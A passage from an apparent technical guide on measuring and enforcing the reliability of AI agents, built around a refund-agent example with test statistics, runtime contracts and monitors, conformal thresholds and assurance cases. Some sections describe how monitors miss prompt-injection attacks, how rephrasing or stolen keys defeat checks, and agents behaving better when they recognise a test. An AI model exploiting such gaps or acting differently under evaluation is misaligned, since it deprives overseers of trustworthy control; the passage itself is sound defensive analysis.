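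An agent can choose the right payment tool for a refund and still send the wrong amount. Yeon and colleagues see a bound on each step as the basis for analysing whole tasks, but they don't provide that analysis. It would have to account for later steps depending on earlier ones.

### One clean record and many attempts

Another difficulty is that a test measures single attempts, while an agent in use may try a task many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study this problem for dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. Testers hope the agent can't do these tasks, so a clean record is one in which every attempt fails.

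Agents rarely complete such tasks, so testers divide a task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. They set up the situation at the start of each milestone and let the agent try from there. In a 2024 study by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones of a task called "Implement paper".

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this record to ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task exceeded 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

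1. The record has 40 failures. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting it to 2.5%, for 97.5% confidence, gives p = 8.8%. Equal probabilities at all four milestones are the worst case for the bounds that follow.
2. Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, which is called full reset. It then needs four successes in a row, with a probability of p⁴, or about 0.00006. In B attempts, such a streak can start at B − 3 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
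3. Now suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. Any four successes are enough, even with failures between them. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record covers only ten attempts.

With a midway checkpoint that saves progress after two milestones, the paper's general bound covers 20 attempts, an intermediate result. For full reset, a computer-assisted proof extends the figure from 169 to 185.

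The difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs if the agent resets fully after each failure, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. An agent that saves files or notes between attempts may be closer to keeping its progress, so testers should find out what it keeps after a failure before they decide how many runs to do.

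All of these figures depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption, which could be false if the agent learns from its failures or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the testers prepared.

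The outcomes of different attempts can also share a cause. Suppose an agent finds a leaked password in 5% of deployments and then passes every milestone, but passes none in the other 95%. Testing each milestone in a fresh deployment would give a 5% pass rate for each. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives a 0.25% chance of passing both in a row, but the real chance is 5%.

The model also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal another way. Such problems may matter in practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

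The shop makes a similar assumption whenever it applies test results to production. Its 2,995 clean runs support the 0.1% limit only if the agent is no more likely to fail with real customers than in the test copy.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the limits of testing long ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

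Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six fixes. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure at the required rate. They add that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that checking the answers takes time.

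The refund agent is partly like this exception, because the shop can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for real customers. The main constraint on testing it is money. Testing a limit of 1 in 100,000 costs $75,000, which a large company might accept, but hardly anyone would pay $750 million to test a limit of 1 in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how likely the system is to keep working. If an observer starts with no knowledge of its failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

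t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 50%. The same formula works for requests. If the agent completes 2,995 test requests without an unauthorised refund, the chance of none among the next month's 10,000 is 2,995 / 12,995, or 23%. The agent would have passed the test for a 0.1% limit, but the shop should still expect an unauthorised refund within the month.

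Other evidence gives only limited help. If a development method has produced a good enough system in all of its n past projects, and we know nothing else about its success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also consider formal proofs, but a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

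In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that they never proposed a fixed limit on how low a failure probability testing can show, although many people took their work to set one at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, and faster computers had already made much longer tests practical.

As tests get longer, though, doubts about the test itself matter more. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 300,000 runs with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 50,000.

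### Adding what is known before the test

The calculation that starts from ignorance is an example of Bayesian inference, which begins with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. If the shop has good reason to expect a reliable agent, it can use a more favourable prior and needs fewer runs. But the prior is hard to justify because nobody can say precisely how likely every possible failure rate is, and an optimistic guess can make the agent appear reliable without enough evidence from the tests.

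*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the basic form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then covers every prior that fits this statement and gives the lowest resulting confidence that the system is within the required limit b.

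After n clean runs, the worst case is an agent that either just meets the goal or just misses the limit. The confidence is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the shop's limit is 0.1% and its goal is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how many clean runs the shop needs to be 95% confident that the agent is within the limit.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Clean runs needed |
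|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |

A strong, well-founded prior removes the need for most of the testing, but a weak one requires more runs than the 2,995 in the ordinary calculation. The goal must also be stricter than the limit. If the two are equal, the formula gives θ no matter how many runs are clean, because the worst case includes an agent that just misses the limit, which is almost impossible to distinguish from one that just meets it.

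Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the same kind of problem for the chance that the next m demands all succeed, including when some test runs failed. With 70% confidence in the goal and 2,995 clean runs, their formula gives at least a 31% chance of a month without an unauthorised refund, slightly better than the 23% from assuming ignorance. Even an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of a clean month.

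They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. When the shop asks whether the agent is within the 0.1% limit, the worst case puts the remaining 30% of the probability just above 1 failure in 1,000. When it asks about a month without failures, the worst case puts that 30% at about 1 in 3,800. An agent with that failure rate could easily pass the test and fail later, while a much worse one would probably have failed during the test. The shop therefore can't use one cautious prior for all its claims.

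Both calculations assume that runs are independent. A real agent may fail in clusters, for example when a misread policy change affects every request for a day. Salako and Zhao extend the method to assessors who doubt independence. They find that if the assessor's confidence is too low before the test, a long record without failures can eventually reduce it. In some scenarios, a clean record leaves the assessor less confident than a record with a few failures would. This is probably because an unreliable system can also run for a long time without failing if its failures come in clusters, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that failures aren't clustered.

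Imprecise probability also avoids a single prior, but it reports a range of results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use it in HIP-LLM, a method for assessing language models. The assessor gives a range for each parameter of the prior, and the method calculates the highest and lowest results those ranges allow.

A simplified version shows when the choice of prior matters. Suppose the shop uses a Beta(α, 1) prior for the failure probability, with α between 0.1 and 1. If the agent fails 12 of 1,000 runs, the estimated failure probability lies between 1.21% and 1.30%, so the prior hardly matters. If it completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the estimate lies between 0.003% and 0.033%. More runs without a failure would lower both ends of this range, but the upper end would remain about ten times the lower.

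HIP-LLM also shares information between related kinds of task, so its estimate for a group with few test runs draws partly on results from the others. It then weights the groups by their share of use. This could help the shop with its rarer requests, but only if they resemble the common ones. In the shop's earlier test, the agent failed 1% of ordinary refunds and 20% of repeat claims, so using the ordinary refunds to estimate reliability on repeat claims could make the repeat claims look safer than they are. The method also requires that tasks share no memory.

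The record of the refund agent's earlier releases is probably the best source of a prior. If ten of them had all met the goal of 1 failure in 10,000 requests, the rule for past projects would give 92% confidence that the next one will too. But showing that a single release met this goal takes about 30,000 requests without a failure, or three months of the shop's traffic. A release with a new model may also have little in common with the previous ten.

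## Limits enforced while the agent runs, and guarantees for combined parts

All these run counts assume that requests arrive at random from the operational profile, but someone trying to cheat the shop chooses requests on purpose.

Suppose one odd phrasing always makes the agent pay a refund that isn't due, and honest customers use it in one of every million requests. A test of 2,995 random requests would miss it 99.7% of the time. The agent would then pass, correctly, because its failure rate in ordinary use is far below 0.1%. But a fraudster who discovers the phrasing can send it 500 times and get 500 refunds. A random test would need about 693,000 runs for a 50% chance of including the phrasing, and those runs would cost about $173,000 at 25 cents each.

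An enforced limit can cover the worst request too. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves a theorem about software that checks each tool call before it runs. Under four assumptions, the system stays within its contract from the contract's start to its close for any sequence of tool-call requests, including one an attacker planned. The proof therefore needs no operational profile and doesn't depend on how the AI model behaves. It does require an accurate formal model of what each operation can do, and each operation must start from the state in which the last one ended. If a clerk pays a refund by hand between two of the agent's steps, the second condition fails unless the formal model allows for it.

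### A contract for the refund agent

A contract of this kind has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its actions. The shop's assumption could be that the identity service gives correct answers and that the payment records are complete and current. The guarantee could have three rules:

1. The agent pays nothing until the identity service has confirmed that the customer owns the order.
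2. No payment exceeds $100.
3. No order gets more than one refund.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, makes the rules precise enough for a program to check:

1. (¬pay U confirmed) ∨ G ¬pay
2. G (pay → amount ≤ 100)
3. G (refunds on this order ≤ 1)

G means "always", U "until", ¬ "not", ∨ "or" and → "implies". Under the first formula, either no payment happens until there is a confirmation, or no payment happens at all.

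A program called a monitor sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs. In this example, a customer asks for $80 for broken headphones.

| Step | Proposed call | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Allow |
| 2 | Pay $80 | Block under rule 1, because nobody has confirmed the customer |
| 3 | Check the customer's identity | Allow, and the service confirms it |
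| 4 | Pay $180, a typing error | Block under rule 2 |
| 5 | Pay $80 | Allow, and the payment goes through but its reply is lost |
| 6 | Pay $80 again | Block under rule 3, because the records show one refund |
| 7 | Tell the customer that the money is on its way | Allow |

The customer gets her $80 once, although the agent proposed three forbidden payments.

Small differences in wording matter. Rule 1 has to require the identity check to pass, since an agent could otherwise run the check, see it fail and pay anyway. Rule 3 has to count refunds in the payment records, because a count of calls in the current conversation would return to zero when the customer opened a new chat.

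A payment still in transit doesn't appear in the records, so the payment service has to enforce rule 3 itself, for example with an idempotency key.

### Four kinds of runtime contract

The simplest approach is a list of separate rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, take a preset action or have the model reconsider. One of the paper's rules requires the user's approval for any transfer to someone outside the family.

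Wang and his co-authors gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. Their rules flagged 333 of these programs, 58 of which turned out to be harmless. For an agent that controls a robot, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories tested and reduced its success on safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that their rule language can express suitable rules, not that a team would think of them in advance. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the robot rules instead, they caught only 71% of the hazards.

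*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which is based on temporal contracts like the shop's. The software turns each formula into a monitor that checks the run event by event. The monitor blocks an event if the agent breaks its guarantee or the environment breaks the assumption, and it distinguishes the two so that engineers know what to repair. Some rules have no deadline, such as "send a confirmation after each refund". The agent could still comply with such a rule at any point in the session, so the monitor reminds the agent and gives its verdict when the session ends.

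Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 customer-service tasks in seven fields, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent added about 0.14 seconds per task. With a weaker model, putting the policy in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work, so an independent replication would be useful.

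Probabilistic behavioural contracts tolerate some lapses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate the condition from an earlier paper. It has three parameters, (p, δ, k), and divides constraints into hard and soft ones. An agent satisfies its contract if both of these statements hold:

- With probability at least p, it meets every hard constraint at every step of the session.
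- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets drops below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the shop has five soft constraints, on matters such as tone and length, and sets p = 0.99, δ = 0.2 and k = 2. The agent may break one soft constraint at any time, because meeting four out of five is enough. If it breaks two, it has two steps to recover. The 0.99 also applies to hard constraints, so the condition by itself would allow a payment over the cap in 1% of sessions, or 100 sessions a month. This statistical guarantee is much weaker than having the payment service reject the call. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed.

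Contracts can also limit cost and time. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an incident in late 2025 in which two agents sent each other requests for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The paper's contracts set budgets for tokens, tool calls, time and money. An agent that delegates work has to divide its own budget, so the shares can't total more than that budget.

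A budget can't stop a model call halfway, because the number of tokens is known only once the call returns. In one of 50 research tasks, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. To keep every request under $0.40, the shop would have to limit the length of each reply and refuse any call that could push the total over that amount. For example, if a call can cost up to $0.05, the agent can't make another call once it has spent more than $0.35.

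On 70 coding problems, a token budget and a limit of three rounds instead of six cut average token use by 90%. The agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. This difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The four approaches differ greatly in how much they prove.

| Approach | Proved | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues | No theorem, but an exact definition of what each rule does | The rules are right, and every action passes through the checker |
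| ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues | If the assumption holds, live checking and later replay agree on any rule whose violation shows at a definite moment | The agent's software reports every event faithfully, and reviewers have caught errors in the contracts |
| Behavioural contracts, as restated by Bhardwaj and colleagues | A bound on long-run drift away from the contract, and one for chains of agents | Drift follows a particular random process, and agents in a chain fail independently once the handoff is sound |
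| Agent Contracts, by Ye and Tan | No theorem about agents, but the sub-budgets add up by construction | The monitor sees all spending, and no single call is too large |

### What can still go wrong

The refund agent can satisfy all three rules and still pay a refund that isn't due, because none of them checks whether the headphones were broken. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) points out that a refund within an agent's authorised limit may still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent.

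Missing rules are a problem in practice. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs by 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. Giving the monitor perfect information about the most influential condition raised that rate by 0.3 percentage points, so most of the gap came from rules that nobody had written. The 98% in the live test is therefore not a general catch rate.

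Rules can also be too strict. On a benchmark with three customer-service fields, Claude 3.7 failed or broke a rule at least once in four attempts at every task. A ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn caused much of this. Without that ban, the share of tasks it completed all four times without breaking a rule rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the field.

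Individually permitted actions can add up to harm. A fraudster with 50 stolen accounts could claim $100 on one order in each, and every payment would satisfy the contract. A limit on the total paid to any one bank card would reduce the loss only if the fraudster reused cards. A limit on total daily payments would cap each day's loss either way, but it would have to be high enough for a normal day. If the fraudster used it up, honest customers would have to wait.

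ContrAgent showed a similar weakness against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. On recorded runs by GPT-4o, the contracts cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, but the monitor had an advantage because it took each task's legitimate recipients from the benchmark's own reference answers. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only changed the agent's written reply. The other 18% led the agent to make a call whose details were all legitimate.

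The monitor can also be wrong about the system's state. It relies on the identity service, so a stolen password may be enough to satisfy rule 1. In the injection test, ContrAgent identified untrusted details by comparing text, which doesn't work once the model has rephrased them. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the keys that sign their policies, and that every check finishes before the action leaves the system. If either assumption is false, the monitor can approve a forbidden action and record it as checked.

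Finally, blocking makes an agent less useful. Rule 3 would turn away a customer whose order contained two broken items. Under the shop's first claim, an unnecessary handover counts as a failure, so wrongly blocking 1% of requests would use up half of the 2% limit. Agents don't always recover from a block. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, the completion rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again when it could have. ContrAgent does tell the agent which rule it broke and what to do next, unlike the silent blocks in the GAP experiments, which left the number of attempts unchanged.

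### Thresholds for requirements that no rule can check

No simple rule can determine whether a message misleads a customer. A language model can give each message a score, but it may be a poor judge. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, checked plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. They conclude that preventing rare but serious errors requires an independently verified mechanism. Without one, a system can only keep the risk below a bound.

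Conformal prediction offers one such bound. It turns an imperfect score into a threshold with a known error rate.

1. People collect n misleading messages that the agent has written, here 99. The model scores each of them, with higher scores for messages that seem more misleading.
2. The shop chooses α, the acceptable chance of missing a misleading message, here 5%.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position α(n + 1) = 0.05 × 100 = 5 as the threshold.
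4. From then on, any message that scores at or above the threshold goes to a clerk before the customer sees it.

If a new misleading message is like the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The message skips review only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. If 2% of the agent's drafts are misleading, about 0.1% of all drafts will be misleading messages that reach a customer without review.

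The calculation works even if the scores are bad, but bad scores make the system less useful. If they were no better than random, the clerk would also have to read 95% of the honest messages.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 messages, about one calibration set in 20 would produce a threshold that misses 9% or more of misleading messages. A shop that wants more certainty needs more examples or a lower threshold.

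The bound also depends on new messages resembling the old ones, so it fails against an attacker who steers the agent into unusual wording, and it may fail after a model update. Bensalem and colleagues mention versions of conformal prediction whose guarantee weakens gradually as the data change, but say nobody has yet extended these to runs of varying length in systems with several layers of checks.

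### The case for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe agents need such a system. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest.

- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
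- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the robot's operating domain. It removes Room 15 from the plan because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer supervises the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

The argument depends on when information becomes available. If the robot makes the same plan on two days, but Room 15 is open on one and closed on the other, a check that uses only the plan must give the same result on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. Similarly, a check of the building just before the robot sets off can't predict whether someone will step in front of the robot later. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three stages either leaves something unchecked or hides the three stages inside one component.

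The second half of that conclusion makes it very hard to refute, because a single program that checks at three different moments would count as three layers. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't show that a single layer is logically impossible. The argument is better read as a case for keeping the stages separate so that an auditor can test each one, and that case is fairly convincing.

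The use of three stages also seems to come from robots. The refund agent needs to check its plan against the refund policy, then check the order and payment records just before it pays. There is no movement to supervise after the payment, so two stages may be enough.

Bensalem and colleagues discuss several other objections. Developers might train a model to be safe from end to end, which would make separate layers unnecessary, but they doubt that this could satisfy a certifier. Running three checks also takes time, so they limit the proposal to agents that can tolerate the delay. And a layer that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score. They report no experiments. They cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but describe this result only as consistent with their argument.

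### Adding up the layers

If each layer holds with probability 0.99, each fails at most 1% of the time. The chance that at least one fails can't be more than the sum, 3%, so all three hold together with probability at least 0.97. In general,

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This is true however the failures depend on each other. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.9703, and if all three layers always failed together, it would be 0.99. When layers are this reliable, assuming independence raises the guaranteed probability only slightly.

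The bound is lower when the layers are weaker. With illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the care robot, the bound is 0.77. If a faulty sensor lowers the second layer to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and improving the other two layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer a formula that adds the chances of two layers failing together. It gives an upper bound, but they mistakenly present it as a tighter lower bound. In their example, it comes to 0.830, while the exact probability is 0.826. A company that used it as a lower bound in a certificate could overstate its system's safety.

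Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact answer without assuming independence:

P(all three hold) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Their illustrative figures give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, which differs from 0.826 because the inputs aren't consistent with each other. To use the formula, a tester has to measure each layer on cases that the earlier layers handled correctly.

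Combining test results also lowers the confidence level. If three separate tests each support a figure of 0.99 at 95% confidence, the combined figure of 0.97 has a confidence of only 85%, because the three 5% chances of error add up to 15%. To keep 95% overall, each test needs a confidence of about 98.3%, which takes 408 clean runs per layer instead of 299.

### When redundancy disappoints

Redundancy combines parts differently. Several agents do the same job, and the system goes with the majority. If three agents each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is

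3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose a fifth of each agent's failures have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy. All three then fail together on 1% of requests. On the rest, each fails independently with probability (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 4.04%, so at least two fail 0.48% of the time. Overall, at least two fail on 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0048 ≈ 1.5% of requests, about twice the rate when all failures are independent.

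Adding agents doesn't remove the 1% failure rate they share. A majority vote of five agents would fail about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. In the worst case, if agents always failed in pairs and the pair was different each time, a majority vote of three would be wrong on 7.5% of requests, more often than a single agent.

Agents built on the same model can share most of their failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different vendor had no further detectable effect.

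Overlapping failures make a chain of agents more reliable but a backup agent less useful. Suppose the refund agent and a second agent each fail on 5% of requests, with the 90% overlap from this experiment. If both must succeed, the pair succeeds on 94.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% if their failures were independent. If the second agent is a backup for the first, both fail on 4.7% of requests instead of 0.25%, so the backup adds little protection.

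Testing the parts in pairs doesn't establish how the whole system performs. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, each of three stages works 60% of the time, and both stages in any pair work 46.5% of the time. The chance that all three work could be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%. A standard statistical model of dependence puts it at 39.2%. If the true chance is 33.0%, collecting more data only narrows the model's estimate around 39.2%.

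Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore compute the lowest reliability consistent with the measurements, without modeling how the stages depend on each other. For one four-stage system, this lower bound was 24.6% from measurements of single stages and pairs, and 41.2% when they added groups of three. If the shop can run its whole system, it should do so and count the failures, which avoids having to infer reliability from the parts.

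Tunctürk and colleagues tested redundancy on their system for reading chemical hazard records. Three models each read the official pages for nine substances ten times, and the vote kept every hazard statement that a majority reported. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official list exactly. The ranges give the failure probability when 20% of requests are easy and again leave out sampling error.

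| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its observed results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, yet it wasn't clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. The two weaker models can outvote the best one.

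The system's single failure came from the voting procedure. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. The calculation for the vote used a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requests for the procedure itself. If the procedure failed on 5% of requests, the system's failure probability would be 8.3% to 10.8%, and it would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

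The test covered only nine substances, and the failures were clustered, with all seven of Gemini's on one substance and Qwen's on three others. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote, so the data can't distinguish the two. The data also provide little evidence about shared failures, because although Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same substance, that would happen four times in seven if their failures were unrelated.

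A shop considering three agents should therefore compare their votes with the decisions of its best single agent on the same requests. It should also make sure the agents vote on each refund before any of them can pay it.

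## Assembling the evidence and deciding on release or certification

Suppose the shop chooses a single agent and fixes its configuration as release 1.0. The shop has results from ordinary tests and fault tests, and a payment service that enforces the cap. Someone now has to decide whether this is enough to let the agent deal with customers. An assurance case helps because it is a written account of the whole argument from evidence to claim, including the assumptions, so other people can look for weak points.

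### A case for the refund agent

The shop's top claim is that release 1.0 can handle refund requests in English for 90 days within the limits the shop has set. For this claim to hold, five sub-claims must all be true. The results are illustrative and come mainly from a final test on 5,000 requests chosen at random from the shop's log.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of requests fail | 70 failures in 5,000 runs, upper bound 1.7% | Live requests resemble those in the log |
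| At most 0.1% lead to an unauthorised refund | 1 in 5,000 runs, upper bound 0.095% | The payment service in the test copy behaves like the real one |
| At most 5% take too long or cost too much | 190 of 5,000 runs at peak load, upper bound 4.3% | The vendor's servers are as fast in production as in the test |
| No payment exceeds $100 | The payment service rejected all 200 larger payments that engineers tried | The agent has no other way to send money |
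| The tested agent is the released agent | Matching records of the model, instructions, tools and harness | The vendor doesn't change the model without notice |

Each upper bound has 95% confidence, so the shop can have only 85% confidence in all three at once.

One untested assumption can invalidate the whole case. In the test copy, the payment service always replies at once, so none of the 5,000 runs included a late payment. In production, payments can be late, and an agent that checks for one too early will pay again. At the fault frequencies and duplicate rates from the earlier fault-test example, this would add double payments on about 0.057% of requests. The upper bound for unauthorised refunds would rise from 0.095% to about 0.15%, which is over the limit, so the top claim would fail. The 5,000 results are valid, but another 50,000 runs in the same copy wouldn't reveal the problem.

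The shop can fix this by having its software create an idempotency key for each refund. It can then inject late payments to confirm that the key works. The strongest remaining doubt is whether the agent does as well with live customers as it did in the test. The bound of 1.7% still meets the 2% limit if the live failure rate is up to 17% higher than the test rate, say 1.6% instead of 1.4%. For unauthorised refunds, the margin is only 5%. If the agent behaves even slightly better when it recognises a test, the difference could easily exceed that margin, so the shop should add evidence from shadow operation before it relies on this sub-claim.

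### Hard limits and trade-offs

Some failures should block a release no matter how well the agent does otherwise. For example, the shop might decide that if the agent discloses another customer's data even once in testing, developers must fix the cause before release.

A clean test isn't enough for such severe failures, though. If none of the 5,000 runs disclosed anyone's data, the shop can claim only that disclosures happen on fewer than 0.06% of requests, which could still mean six a month. The shop also needs an enforced limit, such as a database that returns only the verified customer's records.

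For less serious failures, the shop can make an ordinary business decision, weighing the harm against the cost of prevention. Suppose a second model could check each decision for ten cents and reduce wrong decisions from 1.4% to 1.0% of requests. If a wrong decision costs $15 to put right, the check saves only six cents per request. The shop might still pay for it because 40 fewer customers a month would get a wrong answer.

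Averaging everything into one score hides the difference between these two kinds of failure. Suppose agent A gives the right decision on 98.2% of requests and never discloses data, while agent B gives the right decision on 99.8% but discloses another customer's data on 1%. If the shop averages correctness and safety, B scores 99.4 and A scores 99.1, even though B would make about 100 disclosures a month. A would score higher only if safety had more than 60% of the weight, whereas a hard limit on disclosures would rule out B.

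Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST, points out that accuracy scores count all failures equally, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a production database.

### Fewer permissions when evidence is thin

If the evidence doesn't support the full claim, the shop can release an agent that is allowed to do less. Suppose the shop could do only 1,000 test runs, and none led to an unauthorised refund. This supports a claim that at most 0.3% of runs lead to one, or 30 a month. At up to $100 each, those refunds could cost $3,000, three times what the shop is willing to lose.

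The shop could lower the cap to $30 and have clerks handle larger refunds, which would limit the loss to $900. Or it could keep the $100 cap and give the agent a random third of all requests, which would limit the loss to about $1,000. The random third is better for collecting evidence, because with the lower cap the shop would learn nothing from live use about how the agent handles refunds between $30 and $100.

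A third option is to let the agent propose refunds and have a clerk approve each one. Princeton University researchers call this augmentation, as opposed to automation, where nobody checks the agent's output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. They therefore want a customer-service agent that handles money to meet higher thresholds for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant before it leaves the test environment.

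### VITAL, a framework from drug development

The shop set its own rules for how much evidence to collect. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a more general procedure for agents in drug development. The team, mostly from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, based it on 113 publications and interviews with 18 experts. A company using VITAL defines the agent's use and its risk, puts basic controls in place, tests the agent's behaviour over whole trajectories, and documents the evidence. The amount of evidence depends on a risk score:

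R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves text, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. The reversibility and transparency multipliers run from 1 to 1.5, and the patient multiplier from 1 to 3. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical.

One of AstraZeneca's agents plans and runs analyses of how prevalent diseases are and how doctors treat them. It scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, the lowest score in the high-risk band. Another, which ranks possible sites for clinical trials, scores 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9, so its risk is moderate.

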